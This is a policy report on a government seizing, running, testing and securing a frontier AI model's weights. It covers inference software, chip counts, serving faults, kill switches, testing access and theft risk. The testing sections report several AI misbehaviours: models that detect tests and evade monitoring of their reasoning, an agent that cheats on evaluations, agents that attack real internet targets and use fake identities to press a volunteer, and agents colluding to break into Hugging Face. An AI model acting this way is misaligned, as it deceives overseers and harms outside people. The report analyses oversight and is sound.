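Allard doesn't discuss that, as a model gets better at AI research, its weights come to contain some of the skill that used to exist only in researchers' heads, and a government can copy those weights. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024, AI systems given the code and data behind a published paper could reproduce its results about 20 percent of the time, and that fifteen months later they had little room left to improve on that test. Reproducing a result is much easier than having a good new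 idea, and copied weights would not include what the developer's staff had learned recently. Still, a copy of the weights alone taken in 2028 might help its holder build a successor in a way that a copy taken in 2024 could not.

For now, most of Allard's argument holds if the government wants successor models. He is probably right that it can't compel the people it needs and that it would soon notice their absence. He gives much less reason to think it needs them to run the model it has already taken.

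### The reserve of outside experts

The June memorandum also ordered a partial substitute for the developers' staff, an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, had 120 days to begin setting it up, a deadline that fell on 3 October.

OPM briefly put a draft recruitment website online on 1 December. *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026) summarizes The Washington Sun's report, which relied on screenshots. Under the draft, volunteers would keep their jobs in industry and advise the Defense Department during emergencies on where advanced models are reliable and where they fail. They would need U.S. citizenship and security clearances. An OPM spokesperson confirmed that staff had published the draft by mistake and said it reflected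 the president's order.

Most volunteers would probably become special government employees, a temporary status that federal law limits to 130 days of work a year. Running the seized model in the worked case takes about 15 full-time people, or some 3,450 working days a year at 230 days each. Covering those days would take at least 27 volunteers, each serving the full 130 days. The government could plausibly find that many good engineers, but they would be running a model they had never worked on, in shifts around their other jobs.

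The reserve is much less useful for repairs. Officials said volunteers would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. This is a sensible rule against conflicts of interest, but it would also exclude the people who know a seized model best, because they work for the company that made it. That would leave engineers from rival labs, and officials would have to decide whether to let a competitor's staff examine the model. OPM was still working on the conflict rules when the site appeared. *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026) covers the Army Reserve's Detachment 201, which recruits technology executives and had already drawn similar complaints.

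The government could hire replacements instead, but even its expedited hiring routes routinely take three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI. If the lead changes every seven weeks, it would change about two to four times before a new employee started work. A previous federal hiring drive, the AI Talent Surge, brought in around 250 people in a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*, and its successor concentrates on people early in their careers. Agencies have also been losing the specialists they had. One research group at the Internal Revenue Service lost 63 employees who worked on AI in 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*.

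The government could test the reserve before it needs it. It could call up the volunteers without warning, give them an openly published model about the same size as the seized one, and time how long they take to get it answering questions. It could then ask them to fix a fault deliberately trained into the model.

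## Running a seized model

An agency that has the weights file and the 15 or so people it takes to keep a model running still needs the software the developer runs around the weights and enough chips to hold the weights. Both are easier to get while the developer's engineers are still present.

### What has to come with the weights

| Component | What it does | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
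| Architecture description | Lists the model's layers, their sizes and the calculation that each performs | The model won't run, or runs with a wrong setting and makes more mistakes |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into numbers and back | The output is a string of numbers that nobody can read |
| Chat template | Marks where the user's message, the model's reasoning and its answer begin and end | The model answers badly or mixes up instructions and ordinary text |
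| Inference code | Spreads the calculation over many chips | The model won't load, or is too slow to use |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before each conversation | The model lacks the date, the product's rules and directions for using its tools |
| Tools | Let the model search, run code and open files | The model can only write text |
| Filters and monitors | Block or record misuse | Only the refusals trained into the model remain |

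A tokenizer is a numbered list of text fragments called tokens. If the list gives the number 4,127 to "river", the model receives 4,127 instead of the word. Agents should copy the list, since it takes up only a few megabytes. Without it, a codebreaker could probably rebuild much of the list by studying how often each number appears in the model's output.

The architecture description is also small. Engineers could guess some of it, because a weights file usually labels each block of numbers and gives its dimensions. They would have more trouble guessing details such as the constants that scale one layer's output before the next layer uses it. A model with a slightly wrong constant may still write fluent sentences, so its new owners might blame the model for mistakes they introduced.

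The remaining software can take a lot of work. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes how the developers of vLLM, a free inference program, prepared for Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026. For most models, the chat template is a short piece of text with blanks to fill in. K3 needs a Python program instead, and a second program to separate the model's reasoning, answers and requests for tools. Even then, the developers occasionally saw K3 request a tool in a format that its own software didn't recognize, so the request came back empty.

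K3 also keeps track of a conversation in an unusual way, so the vLLM team had to redesign part of their program's memory management. Moonshot shared the design with them before the release. The finished software depends on several unreleased components, so users have to install it as one prepared package. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3*, that package works with only one generation of Nvidia's software.

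Umans, a company that runs models for customers, had no such help from Moonshot. In *Kimi K3 from day zero*, it reports that it served K3 on release day using only the public download, and it credits vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, which both supported K3 that day. Umans could rely on inference software that others had already written with the developer's help. Nobody outside a closed laboratory has written that software for its models, so Umans' experience doesn't show that an agency could run them from the weights alone. The seizure order should therefore cover the developer's inference code, the exact version of every program the code depends on, and the instructions for assembling them.

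Technicians at an air-gapped site can't download a missing component. Before the agents leave, they should therefore load everything onto a machine with no network connection and ask the model some questions. This test will also show whether the code has to contact one of the developer's servers before it starts.

The agency will want to write its own system prompt, which is a page or more of text. It will also need its own tools, since web search won't work on a network without internet access. A search of the agency's classified files could replace it.

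Agents also have to decide which version of the model to copy. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). National security agencies had a separate version, Claude Gov. If the hypothetical developer has a similar version, an intelligence agency that seizes the public one gets a less useful model than it could have bought.

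Filters are often small models with their own weights, so an agency that wants the public model's protections has to copy those files too. Many agencies won't want the filters. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score and cannot block anything. An agency might still want a similar monitor to catch employees who misuse the model.

### How many chips the model needs

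To answer at a useful speed, a model's weights have to sit in the fast memory attached to AI chips. A current high-end chip, such as Nvidia's B300, has 288 gigabytes. For the 2-terabyte file in the worked case, that means

2,000 ÷ 288 ≈ 6.9,

so seven chips can hold the weights, with 16 gigabytes to spare among them. That leaves almost no room for conversations. While a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. The amount varies with the design, from tens of kilobytes per token to several hundred. At 100 kilobytes, a conversation of 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 words, takes up 2 gigabytes.

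A server usually has eight chips, with 2,304 gigabytes of memory in total. Loading the weights leaves 304 gigabytes, enough for 152 conversations at 2 gigabytes each. Two servers that share one copy of the weights can hold many more conversations than two that each load their own, because sharing frees the memory a second copy would take.

| Chips sharing one copy of the weights | Memory left for conversations | Conversations of 2 GB each | Servers for 10,000 conversations |
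|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 304 GB | 152 | 66 |
| 16 | 2,608 GB | 1,304 | 16 |
| 64 | 16,432 GB | 8,216 | 16 |

These figures are optimistic because the software needs memory too. Umans puts K3's weights at about 1.56 terabytes, and the vLLM team writes that they can "barely fit" on one server with eight B300 chips. A 2-terabyte model would leave even less room, so the first row of the table may not be achievable.

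The chips also have to compute fast enough. Suppose each of 10,000 users receives 20 tokens a second, several times faster than most people read. The chips then have to produce 200,000 tokens a second. For K3, the vLLM team reports more than 2,000 "TPGS" on Nvidia's GB300 systems in the settings that favor total output. The post doesn't define the unit, but it presumably means tokens per second for each chip. On that reading, the agency needs

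200,000 ÷ 2,000 = 100 chips,

or 13 servers. The number would be higher if the 2,000 includes tokens that the model reads, which take less work than the ones it writes. Another clue comes from the team's sample settings, which limit a group of eight chips to 512 conversations at once. At that limit, 10,000 users would need 20 servers.

About 16 to 20 servers might be enough for 10,000 users all waiting for an answer at the same moment, if the seized model runs about as efficiently as K3. A cautious agency could buy 40 to cover breakdowns and busy periods, which is still only 8 percent of the 500 servers that the developer uses. If a typical employee spends a tenth of the day waiting for the model, the same servers could support 100,000 people.

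AI agents that work for hours on their own need far more memory, because they keep much longer records. At 200,000 tokens, each agent takes up 20 gigabytes, so a group of 64 chips could hold 821 of them. Running 10,000 would take 13 groups, or 104 servers. Some designs use less memory. For example, most of K3's layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a record that grows with the conversation.

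Published advice on K3 supports the general scale. According to Hyperstack, which rents out computing power, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips because the model runs more efficiently on large groups of chips with fast links between them. That advice is for production use, and Northflank (2026), another hosting company, notes that Moonshot has published no minimum. The vLLM team puts the minimum at eight B300 chips or 16 of the older B200s. Eight B200s are not enough because their combined memory is 1,536 gigabytes (192 each), just short of what K3's weights need. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* describes a 32-chip setup for the still older H200.

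The *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* lists eight H200s as the smallest unit for running Moonshot's previous generation. An agency that had bought only those eight could not have loaded K3 about eight months later. A government site for seized models should therefore have plenty of room for the next model.

Sixteen servers have 128 chips, a tiny fraction of the 10,000 to 100,000 that Barnett gives for training a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) similarly argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that countries without a frontier developer can realistically aim to run models on their own terms, but that nearly all of them cannot train new ones at the leaders' pace. The United States government has more money and more chips within its borders than those countries do, so hardware is unlikely to stop it from using a seized model, though hardware would matter much more if it wanted to build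 the successor.

### Why the same weights can give worse answers on different chips

Developers don't all use the same chips. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and has to tune its code for each. A government could seize a model whose best code runs on TPUs and have only Nvidia chips to run it on. Its engineers would then have to write or adapt an Nvidia version, and mistakes in that code can make the model's answers worse without stopping it from running.

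Anthropic made mistakes in running its own models in August and September 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults that overlapped for several weeks. The weights were fine throughout. Two of the faults occurred only on TPUs, and the third came from sending requests to the wrong group of servers.

One of the TPU faults began on 25 August, when engineers installed a faulty configuration. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some got code with obvious errors.

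The other TPU fault was harder to find. The inference code picks each next token from those with the highest probabilities. Anthropic's code calculated these probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the program that translates the code for TPUs had moved some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers to save time. Different steps could then give different results for which token was most likely.

As a simplified example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4012, which the 16-bit format rounds to 0.4004. If a 32-bit step sets the cutoff at 0.4012 and a later step compares the rounded number with it, the token falls below the cutoff and the code discards it.

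Anthropic noticed tokens disappearing in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a separate bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain models and numbers of simultaneous requests. The bug appeared and disappeared with unrelated changes, such as whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

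A government site could repeat the routing fault, which did not depend on the type of chip. On 5 August, Anthropic's system began wrongly sending 0.8 percent of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long conversations. After a routine change in how the system spread its load, the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others.

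Anthropic built the model and wrote its code and tests, yet still took weeks to find these faults. Its benchmarks missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An agency with a seized copy would know the system less well and would probably have fewer users to report problems.

The agency would need a large number of test questions. If a fault affects 0.8 percent of requests, the chance that a test of 100 questions never triggers it is

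0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45,

so nearly half of such tests would find nothing. With 600 questions, the chance falls below 1 percent. Even then, an affected answer might look like an ordinary mistake. Engineers would learn more by comparing the probabilities that the model gives each next token on the old chips and on the new ones. Small differences are normal, but a likely token that disappears on one type of chip is a bug. For this test, the agency needs a set of recorded probabilities from the developer's own servers, and it should collect them during the seizure, while those servers are still running the same version.

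An agency could avoid the problem by using the same type of chip as the developer. It could buy Nvidia or Trainium servers, but Google mostly rents out TPUs in its own data centers, so a government that wanted TPUs in a classified building would have to negotiate with Google.

### What the government already runs

The government has some experience running AI models on its own computers, though it got the models by agreement. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Scientists at Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. Los Alamos later moved the machine to a classified network. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine a graphics processor and an ordinary processor. If each chip has 96 gigabytes of fast memory,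 21 of them could hold the worked case's weights, and the whole machine could hold more than 100 copies.

Venado is therefore a fair precedent for hosting weights on government premises, except that the developer wanted the installation to work. A laboratory that installs a seized model might get no help beyond what a court could order.

Most national security users reach models through contractors. The Defense Department has used Claude Gov since March 2025 on platforms that belong to Anthropic's partners, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. For a time, Anthropic was the only AI company approved for classified military use, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, but the Pentagon has since signed classified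 agreements with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division.

These platforms might be the quickest place to run a seized model, because they already have chips, secure connections and users. When the Pentagon decided to remove Claude, Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that technicians could swap models on a classified network in minutes, but that retraining users would take much longer. The swap is presumably that fast when the platform's software already supports the new model. A seized model could take weeks, because engineers would first have to make the developer's code work there. The platform's owner would also have to accept a model that the government had taken by force from a competitor or customer.

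The June memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, could eventually give the government more computing capacity of its own. It gave the White House 90 days, until 3 September, to plan how to provide every security agency with enough computing power. The plan "should include" high-security facilities for advanced AI computing, and a range for testing AI in national security uses if Congress provides the money. The White House text does not state the facilities' size, location or budget, so it is unclear whether they could run a frontier model for 10,000 users. By the arithmetic above, 40 modern servers in a single room would be enough for that many users.

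Agencies also had until 3 October to start exchanging data and models across their separate secure networks. Sharing a seized model this way would save each agency from setting it up on its own. It would also create more copies, which could make the model harder to protect or give up later.

### Whether the developer can switch it off

A customer who uses a model on the developer's servers can lose access at any time, as Fable 5's users did in June. The Pentagon's lawsuit with Anthropic produced good evidence about what happens when a model runs on a classified network instead.

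The government's only justification for calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk was a four-page memorandum, which relied heavily on the claim that the company had backdoor access to Claude after installation. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic replied in an April filing that it had no "kill switch" and could not see or control its models once the Pentagon had deployed them. The company added that the Pentagon could test each model before deployment.

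By the time Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August, the government had backed away from its claim. She wrote that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access". According to her order, Anthropic can't see the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor records, and it has no direct view of how the Pentagon uses the model. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare was a contractual promise that it had no technical means of enforcing.

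The government's lawyers had good reason to contest these facts and had access to the systems, so their concession is strong evidence. It applies to Claude Gov as the Pentagon had installed it, not to a model on an ordinary commercial cloud, and it doesn't rule out that a developer could hide a way in.

A federal appeals court in Washington nonetheless sided with the Pentagon, 2–1, on 25 September in a separate case about a different rule. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and wrote that the department "reasonably feared" the company might redesign Claude to refuse national security work that the contract allowed. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

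The two rulings are consistent on the technical question. A developer that can't reach an installed model can still influence the next version before handing it over. An agency that seizes a copy gets no next version unless it seizes that too, so the developer can change the agency's model only before the seizure. After that, the copy may stop working because a server breaks, agency staff make a mistake or a cloud contractor withdraws its machines, but the developer can't shut it off.

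NSPM-11's rule against companies disabling military AI systems turns this kind of independence into policy. A company must not even possess "the capability to prevent use" of such a system. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the policy to reach companies as contract terms (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

A contract term alone wouldn't meet that standard. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off even if it has promised not to, although it may have to pay damages afterward. To remove that capability, an agency has to run the model on machines the developer can't reach and approve each update before installing it. According to Lin, Claude Gov already worked roughly this way before the memorandum. It is harder to say whether refusals trained into a model count as a capability to "prevent use", but Katsas's opinion suggests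 that a court might accept that they do. The Next Web notes that the clause leaves a company unable to withdraw a deployed model over safety concerns.

The memorandum gives agencies no power to take weights. A company that never sells to the government has nothing to lose under it, and one that does can still decline to supply the next model. An agency on an isolated network would keep the version it had, which would still work but get no fixes from its developer.

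## Testing a seized model

An agency can test a model on far fewer servers than it needs to serve 10,000 people. Two servers would probably be enough for the model in the worked case. How much the testers learn depends more on how much of the model they can access than on the number of servers.

Testers can prove that a model has an ability, but they can hardly ever prove that it lacks one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a successful test as a lower bound on what the model can do. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, held back, or needed a better prompt or more time. Deeper access to the model helps testers rule out some of these explanations.

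### From a customer account to the weights

Testers with an ordinary customer account can check whether the safeguards stop an amateur and whether a known jailbreak still works. But when the model declines a request, they can't tell what it would have done without the safeguards. Developers also limit how many requests a customer may send, which can leave testers with too few answers for reliable statistics (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026).

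A developer can switch off the filters for selected testers and give them a version of the model that was never trained to refuse. The testers then see roughly what an attacker would get after beating every safeguard, although they can still only send text in and read text out.

Testers who hold the weights can also change the model and examine what happens inside it.

| Question | Customer account | Filters off | Weights |
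|---|---|---|---|
| Do the public safeguards work? | Yes, for the attacks that testers think of | Only if testers can also switch the filters back on | Only if testers also have the developer's filters |
| What can the model do when nothing blocks it? | Rarely | Mostly | Mostly, with no limit on time or attempts |
| What could a thief turn it into? | No | Only if the developer also offers fine-tuning | Yes |
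| Is it hiding an ability? | No | Sometimes, if its written reasoning gives it away | More often, through retraining or a look at its internal states |
| Can testers hide their questions from the developer? | No | Not on the developer's servers | Yes |

### What the weights add

Testers can use fine-tuning to bring out a model's hidden abilities. For example, if the model answers questions about pathogens badly, testers can train it on a few dozen correct answers, then ask about other parts of the subject. If its scores rise more than those examples could explain, it probably had the knowledge already.

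Fine-tuning a seized model also tests safeguards that work by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that such filtering was effective for openly published protein models but did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Anyone who steals a model can fine-tune it, so an agency worried about theft needs to know what the model could do afterward.

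With the weights, testers can also read the numbers that the model computes between a question and its answer. To look for lying, they could record these numbers while the model answers some questions honestly and others under instructions to lie, then fit a rule that separates the two sets. The rule might flag other answers as suspicious, though it could miss lies the model tells without being instructed to. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which testers with access to a model's internals found dangerous abilities that questions and answers alone had missed.

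Rare failures are also easier to measure. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, testers have to ask about 30,000 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. With access to the model's probabilities, they can write out the dangerous answer and calculate how likely the model was to produce it. They need to try several wordings, but each takes only one pass through the model.

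Developers can allow nearly all of this testing without handing over the weights. Qi and colleagues stripped GPT-3.5 Turbo of its refusals using OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers could access a model's internal states through a controlled connection, or work on the developer's premises, while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

If the government tested the model through the developer's systems, the developer could watch the tests. It would learn which abilities worried the government, and its staff might see classified questions. A dishonest developer could also connect the testers to a less dangerous model. An agency that runs its own copy avoids these problems once it has confirmed that it seized the right file.

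### What testers still have to supply

An agency that seizes a model's weights still needs test tasks and qualified people to grade the answers. The tasks must resemble a real threat closely enough for the results to be informative. Only an experienced virologist can judge whether a laboratory protocol would work, for example, and having the weights doesn't help the agency find a virologist with a security clearance.

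Testers also need to examine how the model reached its answers. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so a high score can mean that the model found a way around the task. Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it too little computing power. AISI found that agents could solve harder tasks when it raised the limit.

Testers also benefit from knowing how the developer trained the model. They can see where to look if they know how much of the training data dealt with dangerous subjects and how much of that got past the developer's filters. Agents can seize these records along with the weights. Charnock and colleagues argue that model access, information and time can't fully replace one another, so a tester with the weights but only two days may still miss a great deal.

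Having the weights doesn't solve the problem of models that recognize tests. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) measures what it calls "verbalized metagaming", in which the model's reasoning before its answer discusses how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. In the more worrying cases, the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the test. The measure catches only what the model writes down. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, under adversarial conditions, models of this class could evade the company's monitoring of their written reasoning, mostly when testers had instructed them to.

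Testers with the weights could look for an internal pattern that appears when the model suspects a test, suppress it, and see whether the behavior changes. This works only for the patterns they find. The test environment also often contains clues that give the test away. In April AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of a human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agency with its own copy of the weights would have to build a more convincing environment.

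### Testing before release under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5. The order directs several agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

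Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government has to protect the developer's secrets, including from its own insiders.

Thirty days contain about 21 working days. According to Charnock and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, so a developer that grants the full window just about meets that minimum. This would be an improvement on 2025, when AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organization, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

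The order does not specify what kind of access developers should give. Either a customer account or a copy of the weights would fit its wording. The White House's unpublished framework may answer this question.

The 30-day period before release doesn't apply to a model that its developer keeps for internal use, and a model that is dangerous only in biology wouldn't qualify, because the benchmark measures hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that major developers may decline to take part, and that the order relies on existing appropriations, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for the new work.

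The government probably couldn't force developers to take part. A month before the order, Ball and Frazier's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) reviewed the statutes a president might use and found no clear basis for compulsory testing. The Defense Production Act lets officials collect information from companies, but Ball and Frazier read that power as a way to find weak points in supply chains. They recommended a short voluntary test before release, which they expected developers to accept because none would want to have skipped a federal test just before a wave of cyberattacks. If they are right about the law, the government has no clearer power to seize weights for a test than to require the test.

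Developers may feel they have little choice after the Fable 5 letter. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only and reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 broadly only after officials approved in July.

### British tests with the filters off

AISI gets access to American models under voluntary agreements with the developers, as Shepparton News reported. AISI can have the models' filters switched off, and it tests some models before the public can use them.

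The UK cyber evaluation measures hacking ability in two ways. Models attempt 95 separate tasks, such as analyzing a program without its source code, at four levels of difficulty. They also try to break into simulated company networks, which requires a long sequence of steps. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of the expert-level tasks on average, compared with 68.6 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 52.4 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4.

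The gap between the top two is too small to mean much, since it would come to fewer than three tasks even if all 95 had been expert-level.

An attack on one simulated network has 32 steps and, Ball and Frazier say, would take people about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, and only Mythos Preview had completed it before. This proves that GPT-5.5 can carry out the attack, at least on a simulated network, but two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.

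In September, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra's behavior as well as its ability. In simulations, the model attacked software suppliers outside its assigned targets without being asked to. The Next Web reported that a pre-release version with OpenAI's filters off did this in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in its safety overview that, across its own evaluations, Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings may be right, since AISI tested one kind of violation with the filters off and OpenAI was describing an overall pattern. But someone who read only OpenAI's summary would have expected the opposite of AISI's result, which AISI obtained without holding the weights.

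### Who would do the testing

The US government's main testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. By November the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The office gets $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's total at about $15 million by including half of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

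Estimates of the funding gap with Britain differ for the same reason. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, and the Associated Press reports about eight times, but both imply that AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff.

At an assumed cost of $250,000 per person, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. Meta has paid some individual researchers more than $10 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that the office needs resources to attract good people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill that a House committee approved unanimously would provide $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the eventual need is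 closer to $100 million.

CAISI has done a fair amount of testing with its budget. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the office had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the office's agreements also cover testing in classified environments. CAISI and AISI also worked together on Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. They didn't need to seize the model, because Moonshot publishes its weights.

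The office's findings don't bind anyone, though. Transformer reports that the office appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June letter took it offline, but that its work had little influence on the decision. That same month, officials told the office to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By November the office had no permanent head, and the White House had asked the office's staff to report to it informally, two former officials told the Associated Press. That arrangement might bring the office more money and attention, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to trust findings that suit the White House.

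The Energy Department has the computers and clearances that CAISI lacks. Its Venado machine at Los Alamos already runs an OpenAI model, and its weapons laboratories employ people who can judge whether an answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous. Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the department, according to Transformer. But the department gets a frontier model only when a developer agrees. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers to hand over weights on request.

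AISI has no power to compel developers either, but its staff have close ties to the rest of the British government, including its cybersecurity agency. It may be a less reliable partner for the United States than its record suggests, because American policy could end its early access to the models it tests best. Conner lists as an open question whether the unpublished American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

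iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that an independent committee is also due to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess whether the companies are keeping to their voluntary accord with the White House.

### When a test gets out

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs. It switched off the developers' hacking filters and gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the real internet in ten of the runs, some aimed at real people and organizations.

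Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

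The activity began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the tests as they ran. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within about an hour.

AISI had given the agents internet access, so they hadn't broken out of their sandbox. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. Some instructions were also faulty and led agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. The instructions only partly explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI couldn't tell how well the agents understood that their targets were real.

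An OpenAI test went further the same month, when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged messages on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that on 4 August a second independent tester also disclosed incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

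The government can't assume it would do better with a seized model. OpenAI built its own model, and AISI is much better funded than CAISI. An air-gapped site would prevent this kind of accident, but testers there would have to simulate any part of the internet that the model is supposed to use, and the model might detect a poor simulation. AISI has since tightened its network controls and is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. An agency that seized a model would need similar controls before its first test.

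Seized weights are most useful for testing what a thief could do with the model after fine-tuning away its refusals. These tests require even more safeguards, because the testers create the model they were worried about and must contain it.

### Which tests justify taking the weights

Most testing doesn't justify a seizure. An ordinary account is enough to check public safeguards, and AISI's results show how much testers can learn about a model's hacking ability without a seizure when the filters are off. If testers get too little time, or the developer won't switch off the filters, the simplest remedy is to require better access, though that would probably take an act of Congress.

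The government has reason to possess the weights if it needs to know what a thief could do with the model, if its questions are too secret to send to the developer's servers, or if it suspects that the developer is showing testers a different model. Even then, it can ask the developer for a copy before seizing one. Developers already install models on classified networks, where they can't see how the government uses them, and the government could negotiate the right to fine-tune such a copy. There is a case for seizing the weights only if the developer refuses or the government has good reason to distrust it.

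In the worked case, the agency that fears pathogens might be able to copy the file, fine-tune the copy on an isolated machine and have cleared biologists grade its answers. If the model gave advice that would work, the agency would have strong evidence to show a judge when asking for a deletion order. If the model failed, the agency would know only that its own testers hadn't brought the ability out.

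## Keeping the weights secure in government hands

An agency that copies a model's weights has to protect its copy from theft for as long as the model is worth stealing. One theft is enough to lose the secret for good, because the thief can duplicate the file before anyone finds him.

### A second place to steal from

Suppose that thieves have a 5 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer in the worked case. An agency takes a copy and guards it better, with a yearly risk of 3 percent. Both figures are invented. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets out in a given year is

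1 − (0.95 × 0.97) = 0.0785,

or 7.85 percent. The seizure has raised the risk by more than half, although the agency is the more careful holder. The risk falls to 3 percent only if the developer's copies are gone, which nobody can prove.

The yearly risk of theft depends less on whether thefts at the two sites are independent than on how many organizations hold the weights. If thieves could get into both sites through the same flaw, some thefts would overlap and the total would be lower, but it can't fall below the developer's own 5 percent. If the thefts never overlapped, the total would be 8 percent. With three agencies at 3 percent each, plus the developer, the total is about 13 percent.

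Over five years, the chance of a theft is about 23 percent if only the developer has the weights, 34 percent if one agency has them too, and 14 percent if that agency is the only holder. For many models, theft matters for much less than five years, because anyone may be able to download an equally good model within months. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen stays dangerous however old it is.

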